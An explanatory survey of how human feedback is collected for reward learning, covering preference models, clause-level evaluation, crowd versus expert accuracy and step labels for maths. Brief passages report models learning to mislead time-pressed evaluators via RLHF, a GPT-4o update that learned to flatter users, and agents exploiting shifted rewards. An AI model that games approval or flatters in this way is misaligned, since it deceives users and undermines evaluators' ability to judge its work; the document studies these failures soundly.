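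Evaluators' shifting standards make it harder to fit a reward predictor to stored live feedback, because a +1 from the first minute may describe worse behaviour than a −1 from the tenth. Comparisons should be less affected, since an evaluator who has become stricter applies the same stricter standard to both clips.

### What people judge in a short clip

The Bradley–Terry fit described earlier assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people respond more to *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip fell short of the best available.

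Take two delivery drivers, where every block driven costs 1 point and the trip ends at the destination. The first driver is three blocks away, turns up a side street and comes back, which uses two moves and leaves the van where it started. The second driver is ten blocks away and drives two blocks straight towards the destination. When nothing in the task is left to chance,

regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the clip + best total available at the end)

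| | Dawdles near the goal | Drives well from far away |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks from the destination, start and end | 3 and 3 | 10 and 8 |
| Sum of rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best total available at the start | −3 | −10 |
| Rewards in the clip + best total at the end | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 8 = −10 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

The sums are equal, so the usual formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. Using regret in the same logistic curve instead raises the second driver's chance to 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. Most people would probably choose the second driver too, even though the first is still closer to the destination when the clips end.

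The sum of rewards sometimes gives a higher score to worse driving. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car scores higher because only the second has lost any points. The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins brings a high reward but is still a poor decision, and the full regret model scores the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they do.

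Knox and colleagues tested the models with Mechanical Turk workers, who compared clips of a van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep and small amounts for road surfaces and roadblocks. The workers first learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

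Regret predicted people's answers better than the sum of rewards did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.57 for regret. The sum model typically assigned a probability of about 0.54 to the answer people chose, and the regret model about 0.57. The difference was real but small, and neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, which the sum model cannot explain.

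The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into sets of different sizes and trained a policy from each. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 labels or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 20 to 90. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the sum model, which led to worse-than-random driving without them.

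The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people know little about the task. Their own workers had taken a short course on the rewards. An untrained person who cannot tell a sensible detour from a wrong turn may judge the clip by what happens in it, which is closer to judging it by the sum of rewards.

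### What a predictor learns from the wrong assumption

Suppose people judge by regret, but the engineer fits a predictor that assumes they judge by sums of rewards. Regret is also a sum over steps. In the first driver's clip, the wrong turn accounts for the whole regret of 2, and the return to the main road adds none. The predictor can therefore match people's answers by scoring the wrong turn −2 and every sensible move 0. These scores are each move's advantage relative to the best possible driving. The title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) refers to this mistake.

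The mistake can be harmless in the delivery task, because an agent that adds up these scores gets the best possible total, 0, by never taking a wrong turn. But the scores depend on the map. If the city closes a road, the best move changes at many corners and the learned scores become wrong, even though the true penalty is still 1 point per block.

A shift in the scores can do more damage. Comparisons leave the zero point open, so adding 1.5 to every score would fit them equally well. A sensible move then earns 1.5 and a wrong turn loses 0.5. Driving up the side street and back earns 1 point in total, and the van can repeat this forever, whereas it stops earning points once it reaches the destination. Shifting the true rewards causes the same problem. Knox and colleagues point out that changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 leaves the sum model's predictions unchanged but makes the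 best policy avoid the goal. In their grid tasks, the sum model performed catastrophically without a fix for this. The problem goes away if every attempt lasts equally long, which may be one reason researchers often give tasks a fixed length. A predictor that assumes regret does not have this ambiguity, because the shift would change which moves count as mistakes. But computing regret requires the best achievable total under the current predicted rewards, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate it even on a small grid.

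### Whole attempts, and long texts judged clause by clause

Judging whole attempts avoids part of this dispute. If two attempts start from the same position and both run to the end, with no chance involved, the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. The evaluator can see whether the van arrived instead of guessing. But whole attempts take longer to watch, and the evaluator has to combine everything that happened into one answer.

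In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) measured how hard it is to judge whether a long summary is faithful to its source, meaning that the source supports every statement in it. They found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. In 37 of these, people judged the whole summary, and in six they judged smaller parts.

They compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three people judging each summary. In the whole-summary version, evaluators rated story summaries from 1 to 100 and article summaries on a five-point scale. In the finer version, they marked each clause faithful or unfaithful, and the score was the share of faithful clauses. The table shows how much evaluators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

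| Summaries | Judged whole | Judged clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, but evaluators disagreed less when they used the finer labels. This is partly because averaging many yes-or-no answers cancels some of the random errors. Evaluators also no longer had to decide for themselves how many points to deduct for a false statement. But averaging gives a trivial mistake the same weight as one that reverses the meaning of the summary. Marking clauses also does little to measure whether the summary is coherent, which Krishna and colleagues did not test.

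The finer labels took a lot of work. In a related test with deliberately planted errors, evaluators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and nearly two minutes for each of the first five, while they were getting to know the source. At roughly ten words per clause, a typical story summary of 227 words would take one person about a quarter of an hour. Highlighting relevant passages in the source hardly helped, and most evaluators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway.

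Labelling a random half of the clauses produced nearly the same ranking of summaries as labelling all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order. But the spread between evaluators grew by 30 to 40%. For the biomedical articles, evaluators who labelled 30% of the clauses or fewer disagreed more than those who rated each summary as a whole. Labelling half the clauses probably saves less than half the time, because the first few take longest and evaluators still have to label those.

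Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers with professional experience in writing, education or biomedical research as evaluators, because earlier work had found non-experts unsuitable for the task. The study therefore shows that finer units can make skilled people's judgements more consistent, but not whether they would do the same for untrained people. Higher agreement also doesn't rule out bias in the labels.

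Finer units are more likely to help when each one means something to the evaluator by itself. For example, an evaluator can check the claim in a clause against the source, but can judge hardly anything from a single frame of a running robot.

### Adding some detail to a comparison

A designer can also keep the simple comparison and ask the evaluator for a little more detail. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the evaluator chooses the better of two clips and then marks the time steps that mattered for the choice. The marks don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

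To use the marks, the method measures how strongly the predictor's output at each step responds to small changes in what the agent sensed and did there. Training then penalizes the predictor when the steps with strong responses differ from those the evaluator marked. A second penalty favors predictors that rely on only a few steps, since people usually give short explanations.

Karalus tested this on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons and ten runs per condition. With a perfect evaluator, average performance during training was higher with the marks on all three robots, but the gain exceeded the statistical uncertainty only on Hopper. When the evaluator made various kinds of mistakes, the marks clearly helped in some cases and did no apparent harm in the others. Agents reached the same final level with or without the marks, so the benefit was faster learning.

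No people took part. A program generated the marks by analysing which steps mattered to an already trained agent, information an untrained evaluator does not have. Each clip could be up to 50 steps long, so a person comparing two clips might have to look through 100 steps. Karalus acknowledges the extra mental effort but argues that people may need to answer fewer questions. Without timing real evaluators, it is impossible to say whether having fewer questions would make up for the extra effort.

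### Comparing six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons against five other types of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. The other types were ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of a given clip, scores for a general kind of situation, and comparisons between two kinds of situation. Each predictor learned from about 10,000 labels.

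Other types matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Judgements about kinds of situation generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better on a swimming robot. Predictors trained on these judgements were also the least affected when Metz and colleagues added random errors, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Averaging the predictors for all six types worked as well as the best single type on one robot but no better than the average type on another, so collecting more kinds of feedback did not reliably help.

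These results are better evidence of how much information each type of feedback carries than of its value to a team with a fixed budget. Programs generated all the feedback. To score a kind of situation, a program grouped similar moments and averaged their true rewards, and it is not obvious how a person would do that for a robot's joint angles. Metz and colleagues gave each type the same number of labels, but a demonstration from a person usually takes far more effort than a click. They also modelled mistakes as simple random noise, so the experiment cannot show which type is most affected by errors that people share.

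If people can choose how to respond, their choice may itself contain information. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a person can either correct the path of a robot near a patch of lava or switch the robot off. A robot that took account of which option the person picked could rule out more possible goals than one that used only the correction or the shutdown itself. This advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose at random.

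The times below come from different tasks and different people, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

| What the evaluator judges | Time per label | What a predictor can learn | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action, live | A key press within about a second, but the trainer must watch throughout | Which action the trainer approves of in each situation | Feedback lands on the wrong action, or standards shift as the agent improves |
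| Two short clips | 3 to 5 seconds in the 2017 experiments | Rewards for single steps, after many overlapping comparisons | The clip lacks context, or the fit assumes the wrong basis for people's choices |
| Two short clips, with important steps marked | Longer than a plain comparison; Karalus did not time people | The same rewards, possibly from fewer comparisons | People may not know which steps mattered |
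| A whole attempt | At least the time needed to watch or read it | Which attempts succeed overall | The label does not show which step caused the result |
| A long text, clause by clause | About 41 seconds per clause for experienced freelancers | Where the errors are | High cost, and every error counts equally |

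## What untrained evaluators judge well and badly

Each of these formats works only if the evaluator can tell good behaviour from bad. Untrained people usually can when success is visible, such as when a ball knocks down pins or a robot moves to the right. They find it much harder when a mistake looks correct until someone checks it.

### Obvious failures and clear differences

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hid an easy test among ordinary ratings of chatbot responses. In some pairs, one response had been written for a different prompt. The evaluators, native English speakers from the crowdwork site Prolific, rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time.

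They also agreed closely on whether a chatbot had refused a reasonable request, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. They scored 0.64 on factual errors, which are harder to spot than refusals because finding one may mean looking something up.

Even in the easy test, evaluators marked the mismatched responses as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict themselves, although answering the wrong question makes neither more likely. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their answer on each criterion. If so, one person's answers on ten criteria contain less information than ten independent judgments would.

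Non-experts seem to judge more like experts when they compare texts than when they score them. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) cites a finding from OpenAI's work on summaries that, when comparing texts, non-experts agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other.

Non-translators do not always see a smaller gap between human and machine translation than translators do, though. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had both groups rank human and machine translations of news stories. The non-translators had an advanced command of the source language but lacked translation experience. From English into Russian, both groups preferred the human version, translators by 42% to 34% and non-translators by 46% to 36%, with ties making up the rest. From English into German, neither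 group had a significant preference.

From German into English, two translators preferred one of the human translations to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%. The only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%, but that could reflect one person's taste.

### How often evaluators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels in two datasets from 2024 that developers use to train reward predictors for language models. In MultiPref, people compared two responses directly. In HelpSteer2, people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference.

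| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Evaluators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs on which preferences diverged | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The diverging pairs leave out cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

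If two people agree on 65% of two-way choices and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The weighted kappa in the table also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Experts can have low agreement too. The professional translators in Toral's study reached a kappa of only 0.24 to 0.33 with each other, though he used unweighted kappa, so these numbers are not strictly comparable with weighted ones.

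Evaluators can agree often because they know which response is better or because they share a habit, so high agreement does not establish that they are accurate. Two evaluators who are each right 80% of the time, and who make independent mistakes, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of two-way choices. Two evaluators who always pick the longer response agree every time, but they are right only as often as the longer response is better.

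Measuring accuracy directly requires a correct answer to compare with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data typically has none, because people may legitimately want different things. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but any such rate depends on what the researchers counted as the right label.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

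Translation allows a better test, because someone who knows both languages can check each sentence against the source. People also judge the output of many systems in WMT, a yearly translation competition. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from the 2020 competition.

The study used 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 translated from Chinese into English, each one or more sentences long. It compared ten sets of translations for each language pair. Human translators produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets. All evaluators could see the surrounding document.

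| Evaluation | Who judged, per language pair | What they recorded | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd scores | 276 crowd workers for German, 70 for English | A score from 0 to 6 | 1 |
| Professional scores | 6 professional translators | A score from 0 to 6 | 3 |
| Marked errors | 6 other professional translators | Up to five errors, each highlighted and labelled by type and severity | 3 |

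The error marking followed the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, in which errors add points and a lower score is better. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor error adds 1, or 0.1 if it is in punctuation, and a segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A translation with two major errors and one ordinary minor error therefore scores 11. Freitag and colleagues treated these scores as their standard.

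They also had the official results of the competition, in which researchers and translators judged the German output and crowd workers judged the English output. The crowd workers compared the English with a reference translation, so they did not need to know Chinese.

The table below shows how many pairs of systems each evaluation ranked in the same order as the marked errors did, counted from the published rankings. The figure in brackets is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, all divided by the total number of pairs.

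| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Official results | 29 of 45 (0.29) | 18 of 36 (0.00) |
| Crowd scores | 41 of 45 (0.82) | 27 of 45 (0.20) |
| Professional scores | 44 of 45 (0.96) | 44 of 45 (0.98) |

The official Chinese–English results put about half the pairs in the right order, as tossing a coin would. They also placed the only human translation they included last of nine, although ranking by the marked errors put it ahead of every machine. Crowd scores did well for German, but for Chinese–English they ranked a machine first, ahead of both human translations. The professionals placed the same machine seventh.

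Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. That preference may explain how they scored one of the German translations, which linguists had made by rewriting an existing human translation as freely as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. It came last in the official results and fifth in the crowd scores, but both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation.

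The crowd workers and the first group of professionals used the same scale, so the difference between their results comes mainly from who was judging. The crowd was much more lenient. It gave the weakest English–German system 4.85 out of 6, while the professionals gave it 3.32. The crowd's averages for all ten German sets fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' spanned 1.8 points.

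The professionals also supplied three ratings per segment instead of one, which reduces random error. That alone is unlikely to lower a system's average by a point and a half, or to move a free translation from below two machine systems to above all of them. A fairer concern is that the standard also came from professional translators, so it may reflect preferences that translators share.

The two groups of professionals had similar skills and ranked the systems almost identically, even though they gave different amounts of detail. But their scores for single segments correlated at only about 0.5. Having evaluators mark errors therefore changed the scores of single segments much more than the ranking of systems, though some of the segment-level difference is ordinary disagreement between people.

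Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors also distinguishes better between systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese–English systems that differed by 0.04 points in the professional scores and by much more in the marked errors, but the two scales aren't comparable. As a share of the range across all ten sets, the gap was about 9% for the scores and 12% for the marked errors, so the gain in this example is small.

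In the study, evaluators' skill made a large difference when they gave simple scores, while more detailed feedback made little difference to professionals' rankings. No crowd workers marked errors, so the study does not show whether detail would have helped them.

### Cheaper error marking

In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested a simpler kind of marking that needs less training. Evaluators highlight each error and label it major or minor, but don't name its type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The researchers hired bilingual speakers and translators for this method. Professionals with MQM experience did the full marking on the same English–German translations from 2023 for comparison.

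Both groups ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the high-quality MQM annotations from the original competition. The simpler method took 32% less time. The evaluators' final scores were more useful than scores calculated from their highlights, so marking errors may help mainly by making people read carefully before they score.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) claims that non-expert evaluators are sufficient with this method, but does not present this as an established result. The non-experts had no MQM training, but they were native German speakers who could read the English source, and more than half were translators.

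The experiment also shows that evaluators can miss most errors and still rank systems well. The professionals hired for the comparison marked 0.53 errors per segment, while those in the original competition had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the two groups of evaluators. Missed errors do little harm to a ranking if evaluators miss them at similar rates in every system's output.

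For single segments, the correlation with the original annotations was only 0.19 to 0.25. This weak correlation is a bigger problem for a reward predictor, which has to score individual outputs. A policy trained on those scores can also learn to make the kinds of errors that evaluators overlook.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap between groups using the simpler method. Its better-qualified evaluators marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in a WMT campaign, and took a median of 2.46 minutes per segment instead of 34 seconds. The paper argues that the choice of evaluators may matter more than the choice of method. Because the groups differed in both qualifications and time spent, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

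WMT still uses the cheaper method but doesn't rely on untrained people to apply it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used it for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated. WMT (2026) planned to use a version of it again.

### A confident tone hides errors

Hosking and colleagues asked untrained people for detailed labels. These evaluators checked each response against a list of possible faults, such as factual errors, repetition and misrepresenting the request, and answered yes or no for each. A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5.

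Refusing a request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it much less, so they can be hard to detect from a single score. Evaluators' overall scores followed the listed faults more closely when they went through the list first, so a checklist can change the overall score as well as add detail.

A second experiment tested whether tone affects the errors people notice. The researchers added hidden instructions that made language models answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers checked 1,500 responses for errors. The researchers checked 300 themselves and used their labels to estimate the true error rates.

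| Tone of the response | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowd workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As responses became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Cautious responses may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

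Complex language had a weaker effect and did not hide factual errors the way confidence did. The crowd workers marked these errors at about the same rate in simple and complex responses, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers knew what they were testing and labelled only a subset, so their rates are not an impartial standard. Still, the gap between their rates and the crowd's is large for assertive responses, and the crowd's own rate falls as responses become more assertive, regardless of the standard used.

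Lack of time, more than lack of knowledge, may explain why crowd workers missed errors. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was £0.60 for each pair of responses and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that this worker spent less than three minutes reading two responses and checking both for every fault on the list.

The bias also affected overall quality scores, which correlated at 0.68 with how assertive people found a response. Good answers may simply sound more confident, but training a model to raise those scores would also reward an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

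*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a language model on the approval of people with limited time can raise their approval without making its answers more correct.

### Medicine, law and programming

Mistakes in fluent answers are a particular concern when laypeople cannot easily check the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to medical questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished between them.

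Laypeople's ratings had no consistent relationship with the physicians'. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. They placed more trust in Gemini's answers when physicians rated those answers as more accurate. The groups were small, and the raters flagged invented information in less than 1% of answers from any model, so laypeople had few serious errors to miss.

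*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on multiple-choice questions, but 37, 30 and 8 out of 100 when they had to write a judgment. The examiners worried that the models' fluent writing could lead inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments. No inexperienced lawyers took part, so the study could not compare their judgments with the experts'. Newer models may also make different mistakes.

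Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. According to the analysis, this was partly because of their wordy, chatty style. Unlike the translation study, none of this work varies the evaluators' skill and the detail of their feedback separately.

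### Why evaluators disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement between evaluators has causes other than carelessness, so collecting more labels is a less obvious remedy. They read examples of diverging preferences and sorted the causes into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. An example could have several causes, so the percentages for the four classes add up to more than 100.

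| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Layout | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
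| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise wrong output | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 example, the prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so even a more careful evaluator could choose either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

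The researchers inferred the causes themselves and agreed on them only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The share for errors also counts only errors that led to disagreement. If every evaluator misses the same false statement, the pair looks like agreement. The table is good evidence against treating all disagreement as random error, but it doesn't show how often evaluators are wrong.

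Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward predictors often favoured one response as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual label.

### What more labels can and cannot fix

The effect of a mistake on training depends on whether other evaluators make the same one. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless label as a coin toss. Suppose 80% of attentive people prefer the better of two responses, and 30% of labels are careless. Evaluators then choose the better response 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time. A single label is wrong 29% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent labels is wrong only about 1% of the time.

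If careless labeling lowers an 80% preference to 71%, the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.90. More labels won't restore the original difference, but they make it more certain which response is better, which is usually what matters most.

Suppose the evaluators all tend to overrate confident responses. A correct but hesitant response deserves a reward of 1.0 and a confident, wrong one deserves 0.2, but the confident tone makes the wrong one seem 1.5 better. Evaluators then compare 1.0 with 1.7, and about 67% choose the wrong response. With 25 labels, the majority is wrong about 96% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the result worse.

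When evaluators rate answers higher for their tone, the predictor learns to treat that tone as quality, and the policy learns to produce it. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had learned to flatter users in much the same way. Voting or weighting evaluators by reliability can help only if enough of them don't share the bias, or if those who don't can be identified independently. In this example, a few labels from people with the time and knowledge to check the claims would improve the predictor more than thousands of additional quick ones.

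## What expert breakdowns of a task add, and what they cost

Besides giving better verdicts, specialists can break a task into parts, such as steps, types of error or criteria, so that each part gets its own judgement. Several well-known projects used specialists' knowledge only to choose the parts or only to judge them.

### Step labels for school arithmetic

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of step labels and final-answer labels for a language model. The study used grade-school word problems and measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a mistake. In one example of trace error, the model calculated the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days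 in a day".

For the step labels, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the answer. All earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. In the rectangle solution, an annotator would label all ten lines by marking line 6. Uesato and colleagues removed about a fifth of the data, which came from annotators who often disagreed with others and from ambiguous problems, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

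| How the model learned | How its final solution was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Predictor trained on final-answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Predictor trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

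The model that imitated complete solutions made far fewer reasoning mistakes than the one rewarded only for answers, although their final-answer errors were similar. Choosing solutions with a predictor trained on either step labels or final answers reduced both kinds of error further. The two predictors performed almost equally well. Their rates of faulty working differed by less than one percentage point, while the rate for either one ranged from below 1% when both raters had to object to above 6% when one objection was enough. Because step labels were scarce, the predictor trained on them started from the weights of the one trained on final answers.

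The predictor trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its scores agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer itself. When they used this predictor's scores as rewards instead of only checking the final answer, faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not happen in other fields. Faulty working seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, but an assistant that manipulates its users, for example, may well get higher satisfaction ratings.

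### PRM800K and the 78% result

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using a stronger model, harder competition problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They published the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.

Labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A neutral step met all of these conditions except the last. Labelers knew the correct final answer but saw no worked solution, so that they would not favour one way of solving the problem. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

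The researchers chose solutions to label that were likely to improve the predictor. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions and selected those that the current predictor rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The predictor must have misrated at least one step in each selected solution. The researchers then retrained it on the new labels. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer.

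*MM-PRM* (2025), a later paper on automatic labelling, describes the people who labelled PRM800K as human experts. Lightman and colleagues describe a screening test but mention no formal qualifications. Before the main phase, candidates labelled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the mistakes, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Later checks removed people whose work had worsened. The labellers could find errors in competition mathematics, but they were not necessarily mathematicians.

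The predictor estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If every step of a ten-step solution gets 0.98, the score is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. If step 6 gets 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.98⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.08. Multiplication also lowers the scores of longer solutions, so 20 steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67.

For each of 500 test problems, the model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the step-trained predictor's top choice was correct 78.2% of the time. A predictor trained on final-answer labels did only slightly better than picking the most common answer. The step-trained predictor also did best on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 attempts at each. It chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the predictor trained on final answers and 61.3% for the most common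 answer.

The two predictors also differed in their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more detailed feedback. The predictor trained on final answers learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times larger than PRM800K and with no overlap. PRM800K's labelers had mostly seen solutions chosen for their convincing mistakes. A program produced the final-answer labels by checking only the answer, so it marked a solution correct even if faulty working happened to give the right number.

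To compare the labels fairly, Lightman and colleagues trained small predictors on identical sets of solutions, using the large step-trained predictor in place of human labelers. Some small predictors learned from its label for each step, some from its single label for the whole solution, and others only from an answer check. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large predictor worked better than the answer check because it could detect faulty working behind a right answer. These experiments are good evidence that step labels contain more useful information, but weaker evidence of how much of that benefit would survive human mistakes, because a program applies the same standard every time.

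Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a solution wrong adds little information unless the labeler also marks where the error is. Lightman and colleagues think their results are compatible with the earlier study, because a few step labels were about as useful as many final-answer labels in their data too. The difference became large only with more step labels.

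They used the predictor only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Uesato and colleagues did train policies on predictor scores, and found little difference between step-based and answer-based predictors. Policies trained with the step-based predictor gave 12.9% wrong answers, and those trained with the answer-based predictor gave 12.7%.

### Machine-made labels and tool use

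The 78% result and the practice of labelling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand are now mainly of historical interest. *MM-PRM* calls manual labelling costly, slow and hard to scale. Developers now often estimate whether a step is good by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that the step-trained predictors of the time typically failed on mathematics harder than the two datasets used in these studies. They also did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but these labels also contain mistakes. In one of its examples, a mathematically sound step is labelled incorrect because the Lean version cites a theorem in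 a form the software does not accept.

In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested step labels on tasks where a language model uses tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Each step consists of a thought, a choice of tool, the input to the tool and the tool's output. People checked the step labels in the benchmark, but GPT-4o made the labels used to train the predictors. Each predictor then chose the best of 30 attempts at a task.

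| What each training label covered | Chosen attempt was correct |
|---|---|
| A whole step, including the tool's output | 60.3% |
| A whole step, without the output | 55.4% |
| One part of a step, with the output available | 49.5% |
| One part of a step, without the output | 45.7% |

A predictor trained on trajectory labels reached about 49%, so dividing steps into parts removed the entire advantage of step labels. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finest labels may have been noisy or too restrictive.

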